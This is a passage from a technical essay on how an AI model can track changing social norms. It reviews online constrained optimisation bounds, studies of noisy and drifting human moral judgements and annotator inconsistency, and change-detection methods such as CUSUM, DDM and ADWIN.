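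*Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* does not assume that one behaviour stays acceptable throughout, because its comparator has to satisfy only the latest constraint. The paper requires change to slow down like 1/t, and it also restricts where the acceptable set may move. Whenever the system breaches a limit, it learns which side of its action was acceptable, and every later acceptable set must lie on that side. If the assistant once tried x = 0.45 while the limit was 0.4, the limit could later rise to 0.45 but no higher. The rise in support for same-sex marriage would break this condition for any system that had once been too permissive for the norms of the time.

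### A comparator that follows the norm

The standard fix is to use a moving comparator u_1, …, u_T, in which each u_t has to be acceptable only in round t. Sarkar and Sinha's proof for the penalty method needs little change, because the comparator's penalty is still zero in every round. In their Theorem 5.3, the regret and violation bounds both grow by the factor √(1 + P_t), so dynamic regret after t rounds is at most 2GD · √(1 + P_t) · (√t + 1). P_t is the path length of the best acceptable action, so it depends on the loss as well as the norm. Suppose users find warnings most useful at x = 0.5, so the loss is |x − 0.5|. The best acceptable action is then 0.4 under the first norm and 0.6 under the second, and each switch between norms adds 0.2 to P_t. If the loss were −x, the best action would move from 0.4 to 1, and the same switch would add 0.6. The violation bound can also get worse when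 the norm stays fixed and only the users' preferences change.

The table applies the theorem to 10,000 rounds with G = D = 1 and the loss |x − 0.5|. Its last row is for an assistant that always takes the best action under the limit it has just seen.

| | One switch | A switch in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.2 | about 2,000 |
| Factor √(1 + P) | 1.10 | 44.7 |
| Bound on regret | 221 | about 9,000 |
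| Bound on regret per round | 0.022 | 0.90 |
| Bound on hard violation | about 99,000 | about 4 million |
| Violation when copying the latest limit | 0.2 | about 2,000 |

One switch makes the bounds only 10% worse than for a norm that never moves, even though it leaves the static theory without a comparator. The violation bound is still useless at this length, and drops below one per round only after about 5.2 million rounds. (The printed constants are also slightly too small. The bound for gradient descent contains a factor of D + 1 that becomes D in the theorem, which doubles the result when D = 1 but leaves the rates unchanged.)

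With a switch in every round, P grows in proportion to T. The regret bound then settles at about 0.89 per round, while the violation bound grows faster than T. If the switches are unpredictable, even a better proof could not give a violation bound that grows slower than T, as the coin-toss example showed. If the limit alternates, an assistant that knew the pattern would never breach the norm. Path length does not distinguish the two cases. An assistant that copies the latest limit does especially badly when the limit alternates, because it always follows the wrong norm. Staying at 0.5 would halve its violation.

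The repair also requires that some action be acceptable in each round. If half of the users object to any value above 0.4 and the other half to any value below 0.6, a single setting for everybody will always offend someone, whichever comparator is used. The developer would have to give different users different settings or decide whose objections count.

### Using only the latest limit

The assistant in the five-round example followed a simpler rule, projecting only onto the latest acceptable set. This rule also works when no single behaviour is acceptable in every round. The proof of the dynamic regret bound for gradient descent requires u_t to lie in the set the system projects onto after round t. It does, because u_t is acceptable in that round. So the bound G√(T(D² + 2D·P_T)) holds here too, given the right step size. For one switch, it is about 118.

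Violation is just as easy to bound, because the projected action satisfies the latest constraint and can breach the next one only by as much as the constraint has changed in between. From the second round on, hard violation is therefore at most the sum, over rounds, of the largest change in the constraint function at any action.

This rule does badly when limits move back and forth but some behaviour stays acceptable throughout. Suppose the upper limit for coarse language alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. An assistant that climbs in steps of 0.1 exceeds the limit by 0.1 in every second round, for a total excess of 500 over 10,000 rounds. An assistant that remembered every limit would stay at 0.4 after its first strict round and never breach the norm again. Remembering old limits helps if they are likely to return but does harm if people have abandoned them for good.

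### Gradual, periodic and occasional change

Liu and colleagues try to exploit such patterns. Their algorithm, SA-PD, keeps a price μ for breaking the norm. After each round it takes a gradient step on ℓ_t + μ·g_t and then updates the price to μ + β·g_t(x_t), or to zero if that is negative. A breach raises the price and slack lowers it. Three additions respond to different kinds of change:

- For gradual drift, the step size β shrinks when the constraint has recently been moving fast.
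- After an abrupt switch, the algorithm resets the price to zero, because the old price belongs to the old norm.
- In a cycle, the algorithm moves the price towards its average at the same point in earlier cycles, so that it rises before a strict phase begins.

The paper states the following bounds, up to constants, where δ is the largest change between consecutive rounds, K is the number of switches and p is the length of a cycle.

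| Form of change | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | √T + Tδ | √(Tδ) + Tδ |
| Periodic | √T + Tδ | (T/p) · (√(pδ) + pδ + log(T/p)) |
| K switches | √(KT) + K log T | √(KT) |

All of these bounds still require one action that is acceptable in every round, by a margin of at least ξ. The theory therefore does not cover the scam warnings, although they involve only one switch. The violation bounds also contain a factor of 1/ξ and the regret bounds a factor of 1/ξ². If the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, this makes the violation bounds 10 times larger and the regret bounds 100 times larger.

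The violation bound grows in proportion to T when the cycle has a fixed length. For the office chat that is looser on Fridays, p = 5 and δ = 0.2, so the bound is at least 2 per week, ignoring constant factors. An assistant that copied the previous day's limit would breach the norm by 0.2 every Monday and comply on the other days.

The proofs have gaps as well. In the appendix, the regret bound for gradual drift includes a term of order T^(3/4) that is missing from the final statement. Over 10,000 rounds that term is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. The violation bound for gradual drift cannot be right for very small δ. A limit that never moves satisfies the drift condition for every δ, so the bound would imply zero violation. But the system can breach an unknown limit in the first round, before it has seen anything.

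Liu and colleagues also claim that any algorithm must have violation of at least order √(KT) on some sequence with K switches, but their example does not support this. Actions lie between −1 and 1. In even-numbered segments the loss is x and the constraint is x ≤ 1/2, and in odd-numbered segments the loss is −x and the constraint is −x ≤ 1/2. The argument requires low loss to conflict with compliance. However, the action with the lowest loss is −1 in even segments and 1 in odd ones, and both satisfy the constraint with 3/2 to spare. A system that always plays 0 also satisfies the constraint in every segment.

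The claim is also false in general when the system sees the whole constraint after each round. A system that follows the latest limit it has seen can breach the norm only in the first round and at the K switches. If K = 4 and each switch changes the limit by at most 1, its total violation after the first round is at most 4, whereas √(KT) is 200 for T = 10,000.

The simulations are better evidence for the algorithm. Liu and colleagues compared SA-PD with two other methods in tests of 10,000 rounds each. One method was similar but had a fixed step size, and the other used a virtual queue, which keeps a running backlog of breaches. In the synthetic tests, the system chose ten numbers between 0 and 1 whose sum had to stay within a changing budget. The other tests used real data on electricity demand, road traffic and the load on a transformer, with limits the researchers constructed.

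| Test | Violation, fixed step | Violation, virtual queue | Violation, SA-PD | Loss of SA-PD relative to fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with a cycle of 200 rounds | 343 | 937 | 105 | +4% |
| Budget with 20 switches | 340 | 855 | 123 | +8% |
| Electricity demand, daily cycle | 163 | 338 | 77 | +3% |
| Road traffic, loose limit | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0% |
| Transformer, 8 maintenance windows | 178 | 191 | 163 | +2% |

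SA-PD had the lowest violation in every test, and its loss was only slightly higher than with the fixed step size. The gains were large in the synthetic tests and for electricity, but small for the transformer, where switches were abrupt and the limit stayed low for 100 rounds at a time. Removing the reset from the synthetic test with 20 switches raised violation by 38%.

Neither competing method projects onto the latest limit, and comparing SA-PD with one that did would have been a harder test. In the cyclical test, the budget falls by 0.6 in each of 50 cycles, so a system that kept to the latest budget would have had a total violation of at most 30 after the first round. In the test with 20 switches, the budget drops by 0.75 at most 20 times, so the total would have been at most 15. SA-PD's totals were 105 and 123, respectively. Its advantage is that it never has to project onto the changing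 set, which can take a lot of computation when a constraint has a complicated shape.

The paper also reports a 55% reduction in violation for gradual drift, but its description of that test must contain an error. After about round 1,500, the printed formula makes the budget negative half the time. No choice of numbers would be acceptable in those rounds, so total violation would be at least 19,000 for any method, but the reported totals are between 142 and 1,379.

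### Avoiding every breach

A safety margin can prevent every breach when a norm moves slowly. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that a system can do this and still keep its dynamic regret sublinear. They do not need a single action that is acceptable throughout. Their conditions on the norm are that

- the constraint function changes by at most δ between rounds, at any action, and the system knows δ,
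- each round has some action that is acceptable by a fixed margin, which may be a different action each time, and
- the system knows one acceptable action for the first round.

In its simplest form, the method chooses the action that would have had the lowest loss in the previous round, among those that satisfied that round's constraint by a margin of at least δ.

The drifting range starts at 0.3 to 0.6 and moves up by 0.02 a year, so with one round a year the assistant keeps 0.02 away from each end of last year's range. It first chooses between 0.32 and 0.58, and ten years later between 0.52 and 0.78. It never breaches the norm, even after sixteen years, when no single action has been acceptable throughout. The method needs a range at least 2δ wide, because tightening a narrower one leaves no actions to choose from.

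This safety comes with higher regret. For losses that curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola, regret is of order √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f is the total change in the losses and V_g = δT bounds the total change in the constraints. With 100 rounds a year and the same drift, δ is 0.0002. Over 10,000 rounds, V_g is 2, and if the losses stay fixed, the regret is about 141 before constants. For losses that are only convex, the order rises to (V_f + V_g)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or about 585 in the same example. If δ stays constant as T grows, none of these bounds is sublinear.

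Finding the best action under a constraint in every round can take a lot of computation. One version reduces this by doing so only once, at the start, and afterwards adjusting a penalty for coming close to the limit. It needs two step sizes because it must raise the penalty by a large step when the system is within δ of the limit, but may lower it only by a small step otherwise. For merely convex losses, this version's regret is of order (V_f + V_g)^(1/7) · T^(6/7), or nearly 3,000 in the same example.

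Other methods avoid violations entirely under different restrictions. Hamoud and colleagues cite work by Hutchinson and Alizadeh on norms that only loosen, so that an acceptable action stays acceptable. For a norm that never changes, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) gives a method with √T regret and no violations if the system knows one action that is acceptable with some margin. The system needs to see only the constraint's value and slope at the action it took. Without a known safe action, the system complies after on the order of log T rounds.

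No margin would have prevented a breach in the scam example. Every action acceptable in round 5,000 was at least 0.2 too low in round 5,001, and a system that adjusted before the change would have broken the earlier norm. Hamoud and colleagues accept that safety may be impossible when norms change abruptly. Their method also requires observing the previous constraint exactly. If reports can be wrong by up to 0.05, a system must stay δ + 0.05 inside the reported limit to keep the same guarantee.

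## Telling a changed norm from a noisy answer

Most of the guarantees described so far require exact reports of the norm, but people sometimes answer the same question differently even when their standards have not changed.

### The same question, asked again

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life the patient would gain, the number of dependents, the time on the waiting list and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers asked each participant to complete five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions.

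Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice, with the patients and facts shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the two easiest comparisons, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

Participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and least often in the two easiest. Someone who answered by tossing a coin at each of ten presentations would depart from her more frequent answer about 38% of the time. If a participant departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers will differ 32% of the time, and she will appear to have changed her mind.

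Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the unstable answers. A participant's answers were less stable when the two patients scored about equally on her own weighting of the facts, when she used more of the facts, and when she took longer to decide.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found much the same. It analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, individuals gave the same answer each time in about 99% of cases. The abstract reports instability of 10–18% on controversial cases, but the range was 10–14% for the four cases that really divided participants. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment never changed an answer to a repeated case. That experiment also asked participants to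 confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so accidental selections explain little of the instability.

In both studies, close calls produced the least stable answers. If the limit for coarse language is 0.5, people will probably give the same verdict on replies at 0.1 and 0.9 every day, but their verdicts on 0.45 and 0.55 will waver, and a system needs those verdicts to find the limit. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI responses after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. This gives cleaner data but discards most of the evidence about borderline cases.

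### Reflection or fatigue

A person can also change the rule behind her answers. To check for this, the kidney researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between a participant's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (ρ = −0.12). If the differences were only noise, sessions two days apart would differ as much as sessions a week apart, so the decline suggests some lasting change. The effect is small, since time accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in how the pairs of sessions rank on agreement.

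Disagreement between models fitted to a person's different sessions exaggerates how much the person changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who always applied the same rule. In the larger experiment, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of predictions, compared with 80% for real participants. Models fitted to two different people agreed on 73%. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would have appeared even if the person had always applied the same rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine percentage points as evidence that people change their rules, but random errors in applying a fixed rule would also lower agreement.

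*Moral Change or Noise?* divides its participants into four groups, by whether their answers to repeated cases were more or less stable than the median and whether their fitted rules were.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted rule | People | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Became simpler, relying more on the most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Became simpler, from a more complex start |
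| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts, with shifting weights |

The evidence for shifting weights in the last group is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured the shift by adding up the size of the change from each session to the next. That total can never fall, so it would grow even if the changes were pure noise.

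Models trained on one participant at a time had an error rate in predicting choices that was 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but that model predicted every group less well than the single-participant models did. In three of four tests, prediction errors in the last group also became more common with time since training, though only by a few points over the remaining sessions. Either lasting change or growing fatigue would cause such a rise.

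Fatigue is also a possible explanation for the rules that became simpler. Suppose that a participant starts by weighing waiting time, dependents and expected years of life, and by the fifth session decides almost entirely on expected years. She may have thought about the problem and concluded that expected years matter most. Or, after 240 comparisons, she may be tired and taking a shortcut. Her choices are the same either way, but a developer should use her late answers in the first case and her early ones in the second. Response times would not settle the matter, since practice and impatience can both make people faster. The researchers conclude that a developer needs to know why people changed their answers, and that choices alone cannot reveal it. (Even a well-considered change may not be one that a system ought to follow.)

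### Errors that do not cancel

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that errors cancel out over many annotators. In one of the paper's two datasets, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, if careless raters are more lenient, a developer who recruits more of them will record a loosening norm even though nobody's standard has changed.

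Wording can have a similar effect. One person rated the harm of a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100, and that of an equivalent request in different technical language at 0. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Researchers who reword a survey's questions between years could easily mistake this effect for drift.

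In the second dataset, one person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think she had no opinion about it and answered because the task required an answer. Averaging such ratings gives a precise number that doesn't correspond to any opinion. They attributed 25 of the 44 large inconsistencies they found on identical material to a lack of opinion, mostly by judging whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

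### Two situations with the same reports

The trouble that noise causes also has a formal counterpart. In the model that Aggarwal studies, the system receives one report of the constraint value in each round, with an error that averages zero. Suppose that an assistant again chooses how coarse to be, with the loss −x, in one of two offices:

- In the careless office, the limit is always 0.5, but a coin toss decides in each round whether people report it as 0.3 or 0.7.
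- In the divided office, the assistant talks to a different person each time. A coin toss decides whether that person's limit is 0.3 or 0.7, and everyone reports it exactly.

The assistant receives the same random series of 0.3s and 0.7s in both offices. Its actions depend only on past reports and perhaps on its own random choices, so it takes the same actions with the same probabilities in both. But in the careless office it should use 0.5, and anything lower adds to its regret, whereas in the divided office anything above 0.3 breaches the norm for half of the people it talks to.

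An action x has a regret of 0.5 − x per round in the careless office. In the divided office, its average hard violation per round is half of any amount by which x exceeds 0.3, plus half of any amount by which it exceeds 0.7. The totals over 10,000 rounds are as follows.

| Action in every round | Regret, careless office | Hard violation, divided office | Regret plus twice the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
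| 0.3 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.433 | 667 | 667 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | −2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last column never falls below 2,000, and the proof needs only three cases:

1. For x between 0.3 and 0.7, regret plus twice the violation is (0.5 − x) + (x − 0.3) = 0.2 per round.
2. For x below 0.3, there is no violation, and the regret alone is more than 0.2.
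3. For x above 0.7, the sum is (0.5 − x) + (x − 0.3) + (x − 0.7) = x − 0.5, which is again more than 0.2.

This holds for every action, so it also holds for any system that varies its actions. Over T rounds, regret in one office plus twice the violation in the other is at least 0.2T, so at least one of the two totals must be 0.2T/3 or more. That is 667 over 10,000 rounds and about 66,700 over a million. The bound grows in proportion to T, so more data does not help. In general, if the errors have standard deviation σ, the larger total is at least T/3 times the smaller of σ and ½.

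The conflict arises because the reports contain no information about which office the assistant is in, not because the offices lack a mutually acceptable action. Nobody in either office objects to 0.3 or less in any round.

### If the system knows how noisy the reports are

An assistant could tell these two offices apart if it were given the size of the reporting errors. If the errors were known to be zero, for instance, the 0.3s and 0.7s would have to be real limits. Aggarwal therefore proves a second bound for normally distributed errors with a known standard deviation.

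The proof again uses two situations with a limit that jumps in every round. The jumps have the same average and the same spread in both, and match in further statistical respects too, but the lowest limit that ever occurs is different. A system that wants to avoid breaches needs to know that lowest limit, and normal errors blur it so much that an enormous number of reports is necessary to find it. As a result, the larger of regret and hard violation must grow at least like

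T · (ln ln T / ln T)²,

apart from a constant that depends on the noise. The factor after T does shrink, from 0.058 at 10,000 rounds to 0.021 at a billion. Growth slower than T is therefore not ruled out, but growth like √T, or even T^0.99, is.

This second bound is much weaker in practice than the first. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the inequality as printed guarantees a total of only about 0.8 after 10,000 rounds and 44 after a million, both far below √T. The bound describes what must happen eventually, so a system with well-understood noise could still do well over any realistic period.

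### Why budgets are easier

Noise does less damage when good rounds may offset bad ones. Suppose a system is exactly at the limit in every round, and people report its constraint value with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.2. Adding up only the positive reports gives about 0.08 per round, or 800 over 10,000 rounds, even though the system never exceeded the limit. If the system adds up all the reports, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically around 20.

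Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, uses this to control budget violation. It resembles the penalty method of Sinha and Vaze, with two main differences. First, negative reports can offset positive ones in LEDGER's running total, although the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Second, LEDGER fixes the weight on the constraint before the new report arrives, so an error in that report cannot affect the weight in the same round. LEDGER also caps extreme reports and subtracts a small amount from the total each round.

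LEDGER's expected regret is of order √T and its expected budget violation is of order √(T log T), but the constants are large. With D = G = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound on budget violation is 0.94 per round after 10,000 rounds, which is hardly better than no bound. After a million rounds, the per-round bounds are 0.11 for budget violation and 0.004 for regret.

No algorithm can avoid a trade-off between the two. Over T rounds, a system that always keeps its expected budget violation to B or less must, in the worst case, have a regret of at least

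(T/4) · e^(−4B²/(σ²T)).

For 10,000 rounds and σ = 0.2, regret can be as low as 46 if a budget violation of up to 20 is allowed, but the minimum rises to 920 if the violation can be at most 10. This is true even though the limit stays fixed throughout. The system has to distinguish a situation where every action is acceptable from one where only the plainest language is. The reported values in the two situations differ by only 0.002 on average, which is also the standard error of an average of all 10,000 reports, so even at the end the system can barely tell which situation it is in.

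Noisy reports are therefore manageable for the office assistant that may send each employee an average of one unprompted reminder a day, but they remain a serious problem for insults. In the divided office, an assistant that always uses 0.5 has a budget violation of only about 25 over 10,000 rounds, because strict and relaxed listeners alternate often enough to balance out. Its hard violation is 1,000, all of it experienced by the strict half of the staff.

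### A slowly moving norm

Aggarwal's impossibility result relies on a construction in which the limit jumps every round and knowing one round's limit doesn't help predict the next. It therefore does not show that a system cannot follow drift. The everyday norms and opinions in the surveys mostly moved slowly and stayed close to where they had been, so recent reports are informative about the present.

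Suppose the limit drifts by 0.02 a year, people report it 100 times a year, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. An assistant that averages the last 10 reports will typically be wrong by 0.06, almost entirely because of noise. If it averages the last 1,000, the noise almost disappears, but the average lags the limit by 0.1. Averaging about 126 reports, or 15 months' worth, minimizes the typical error, at 0.02. An assistant that stayed 0.06 below that average would keep within the limit in more than 99% of rounds, even while the limit was falling.

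Averaging works only while the change is gradual. If the limit fell overnight from 0.6 to 0.3, the average would still be 0.15 too high after 63 new reports, and a system would need a statistical change detector to react sooner. Averaging also hides disagreement. In the divided office, the average report settles at 0.5, which looks like a stable norm even though nobody there holds that limit.

### Asking twice

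A second report in the same round would let the assistant tell the two offices apart. If it asked each person twice and the errors were independent, the two answers would differ half of the time in the careless office and never in the divided one. Careless staff would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving ten matching pairs in a row. The assistant could then settle on 0.5 or 0.3, depending on which office it was in. Aggarwal's proof does not cover this case because it assumes only one report per round.

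Psychologists use the same idea to separate errors from changes of mind. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) describe a method for studying choices between gambles that presents each problem to participants at least twice per session. The method assumes that preferences don't change within a short session, so any reversal within one is an error. Reversals between sessions can then show how often preferences really changed.

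Suppose a participant errs in 10% of her answers. Two answers to the same question in one session will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If her preference never changes, answers from different sessions will also differ 18% of the time. If they differ 24.4% of the time, her preference must have differed in 10% of the pairs of sessions, since 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 82% = 24.4%. The larger kidney study showed each repeated comparison twice per session, so its data would allow this calculation, but the 6–20% figure doesn't, because it combines reversals within and between sessions.

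Birnbaum and Wan also cite earlier experiments in which people reversed fewer preferences between sessions held close together than between sessions held far apart. This matches the small decline in agreement in the kidney study and suggests that preferences drift gradually.

Asking twice in one session has two weaknesses. A participant who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which makes her look more reliable than she is. A bad mood that lasts all session affects both answers, so researchers would count it as a change of preference even if it has passed by the next day. To find out whether a change lasts, they need at least a third session.

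Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, took this approach with the 183 General Social Survey questions from their earlier study, fitting models to the answers from all three waves instead of predicting only the last. Of 536 combinations of question and panel, 71% fitted settled dispositions better, 16% fitted active updating better, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every panel: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, or had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun normally stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

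Given these results, a system that tracks norms could treat a changed answer as temporary until later answers confirm it. But Vaisey and Kiley's method does not measure how many people changed, and *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces much of the disagreement among such studies to their focus on whether people change instead of how much. For a system that has to set a limit, a small change in many people may matter more than a complete reversal in a few.

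Repeating questions costs money that a developer could spend on new ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset, which may be enough to estimate how noisy the answers are. They also point out that repetition doesn't reveal when annotators interpret the same word differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

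### Asking why

Asking participants why their answers changed could distinguish reflection from fatigue, which repeating the questions cannot do. A participant in the kidney study who stops counting past crimes might explain that medical care should not be a further punishment, which would be a new standard. Another might admit that by the fourth session she was looking only at the first line, which would be a reason to discard those answers.

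However, people do not always explain their own choices accurately. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI replies and explain their choice. In 200 trials, the reply they had chosen was secretly swapped for the one they had rejected before they explained their choice. Participants failed to report the switch in 91% of those trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. These explanations were no shorter than those for real choices and took no less time to write. The replies were unfamiliar text that few people have strong feelings about. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed a third to a half of the switches. People's reasons may therefore be more trustworthy where they hold firm views.

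The kidney study also found a gap between the reasons participants gave and the choices they made. Those with the most stable answers relied on few facts when choosing, but gave weight to more facts in their own ratings.

A developer can check a stated reason against later choices. If a participant says she no longer counts past crimes, the developer could use the next session to have her choose between two patients who are alike except that one has criminal convictions and a slightly stronger claim in one other respect. If she means what she said, she should choose that patient, and do so again a week later when the names and the order have changed.

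## Detecting a change: delay against false alarms

If complaints about an assistant's language rise from 1% of its replies to 2%, people may have become stricter, or the assistant may be getting different work. Suppose 0.5% of its office banter and 5.5% of its condolence letters draw complaints. If letters grow from 10% of its output to 30%, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 2%, although nobody's standards have changed.

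### Different inputs or different standards

The overall complaint rate is the average of the complaint rates for each kind of situation, weighted by how common each kind is. An input shift changes how common the situations are, while norm drift changes how people judge the same behaviour in the same situation. The system may also have changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, its search and other tools, the user feedback loop and the refusal policy as possible sources of drift. If people are asked to judge the same replies again, none of these sources can explain a change in their judgements.

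Norm drift can be impossible to detect without fresh human judgements. If people come to object to a joke they used to enjoy, the requests and replies may look exactly as before, and a program that inspects only those would miss the change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore harmless changes, but its method needs true labels for at least some cases. Other methods need no labels, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that these methods' guarantees depend on hard-to-check assumptions about how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that learned the old norm would fill in missing judgements using that norm, so the assumptions are likely to fail just when the norm changes.

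### CUSUM

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method for noticing when a factory's output gets worse. The user chooses a normal rate and a raised rate worth catching. For complaints that rise from 1% to 2%, it works as follows:

1. Score each judgement by the logarithm of how much likelier it is at the raised rate. A complaint scores ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69, and a judgement without a complaint scores ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.010.
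2. Add the score to a running total W, and set W to zero if it would become negative.
3. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

While the true rate is 1%, W tends to fall by about 0.003 per judgement and keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 2%, W tends to rise by about 0.004. The reset in step 2 matters because a long calm period would otherwise build up credit and delay the alarm. (Budget violation follows the same rule, with constraint values in place of scores.)

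The threshold sets the balance between detection speed and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

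### How long a detector has to wait

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how fast any detector can be. He fixed the average number of judgements before a false alarm, γ, and looked at the expected delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable delay approaches

ln γ / D,

where D is the average information in one judgement after the change, measured by the average CUSUM score. (Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit, and others later proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal by his criterion.

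For a rise from 1% to 2%, D = 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039. With one false alarm per 100,000 judgements, ln γ is 11.5, and the delay is about 2,900 judgements. For a rise from 1% to 5%, D is 0.041 and the delay is about 280 judgements.

The formula overestimates the delay when each judgement carries so little information. In the first case, a CUSUM with a threshold of 11.5 would give a false alarm about once every 40 million judgements, when the intended rate is one per 100,000. The last column below therefore uses standard approximations for a CUSUM whose threshold gives the intended rate.

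| Complaint rate after the change | Information per judgement, D | Delay by the formula | Delay with an adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 10,500 | 3,300 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,900 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 280 | 170 |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 judgements to the delay in detecting a rise in complaints to 2%. Better evidence shortens the delay much more than tolerating extra false alarms does. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to a language model that starts to make things up, using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of one). It estimates that each token carries about 3.5 units of information, roughly 900 times as much as a judgement in the 2% example. At that rate, three or four tokens would be enough to detect the change.

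The delay in days depends on how fast judgements arrive. Collecting 2,900 judgements would take a developer about three days at 1,000 a day, or 29 years at 100 a year.

CUSUM can also fail if the developer picks the wrong raised rate. A version tuned to catch a rise to 5% tends to drift back towards zero when the true rate is 2%, so it may miss the change for a very long time. A version tuned to 2% still catches a rise to 5%, but after about 460 judgements instead of 280. Tuning for the smallest change that matters is therefore safer. The calculations also assume that judgements are independent. Seventeen complaints in a row raise W from zero to above 11.5, and a single reply that spreads on social media could produce that many in an afternoon.

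### Detectors that set their own baseline

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, does not need to know either rate in advance. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for a program that makes predictions and then learns whether each was right. For an assistant, an error would be a reply that it considered acceptable and a person rejected. DDM works like this:

1. After i examples, calculate the error rate p so far and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
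2. Remember the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning when p + s exceeds the remembered p by two of the remembered standard deviations, and start storing examples.
4. Declare a change when the excess reaches three standard deviations, and train a new model on the examples stored since the warning.

If the error rate falls again after a warning, DDM treats it as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

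Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial problems with known changes. In one with abrupt changes, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35% to 0.2%. In the only one with gradual change, the network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although a decision tree's fell from 20.5% to 10.9%. They also predicted electricity price movements in Australia, where nobody knew when or whether the pattern had changed. For the last day, a decision tree with DDM had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all past data. No other starting point for the training data would have given a lower error rate.

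DDM handles rare complaints less well. At a complaint rate of 1%, there is a 74% chance that the first 30 judgements contain no complaint. The stored values are then zero, and the first complaint sets off the alarm. Later, DDM reacts more slowly the longer a norm has been stable, because p averages over every judgement since the last change. If the rate doubles after 10,000 judgements at 1%, DDM needs about 2,500 more to detect the change, ignoring chance fluctuations. After a million judgements at 1%, it needs about 20,000.

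ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids this by adjusting the length of its window of recent results. It divides the window at many possible points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the developer does not have to guess how quickly norms move. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, prove limits on how often it raises false alarms and misses changes.

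### Checking after every judgement

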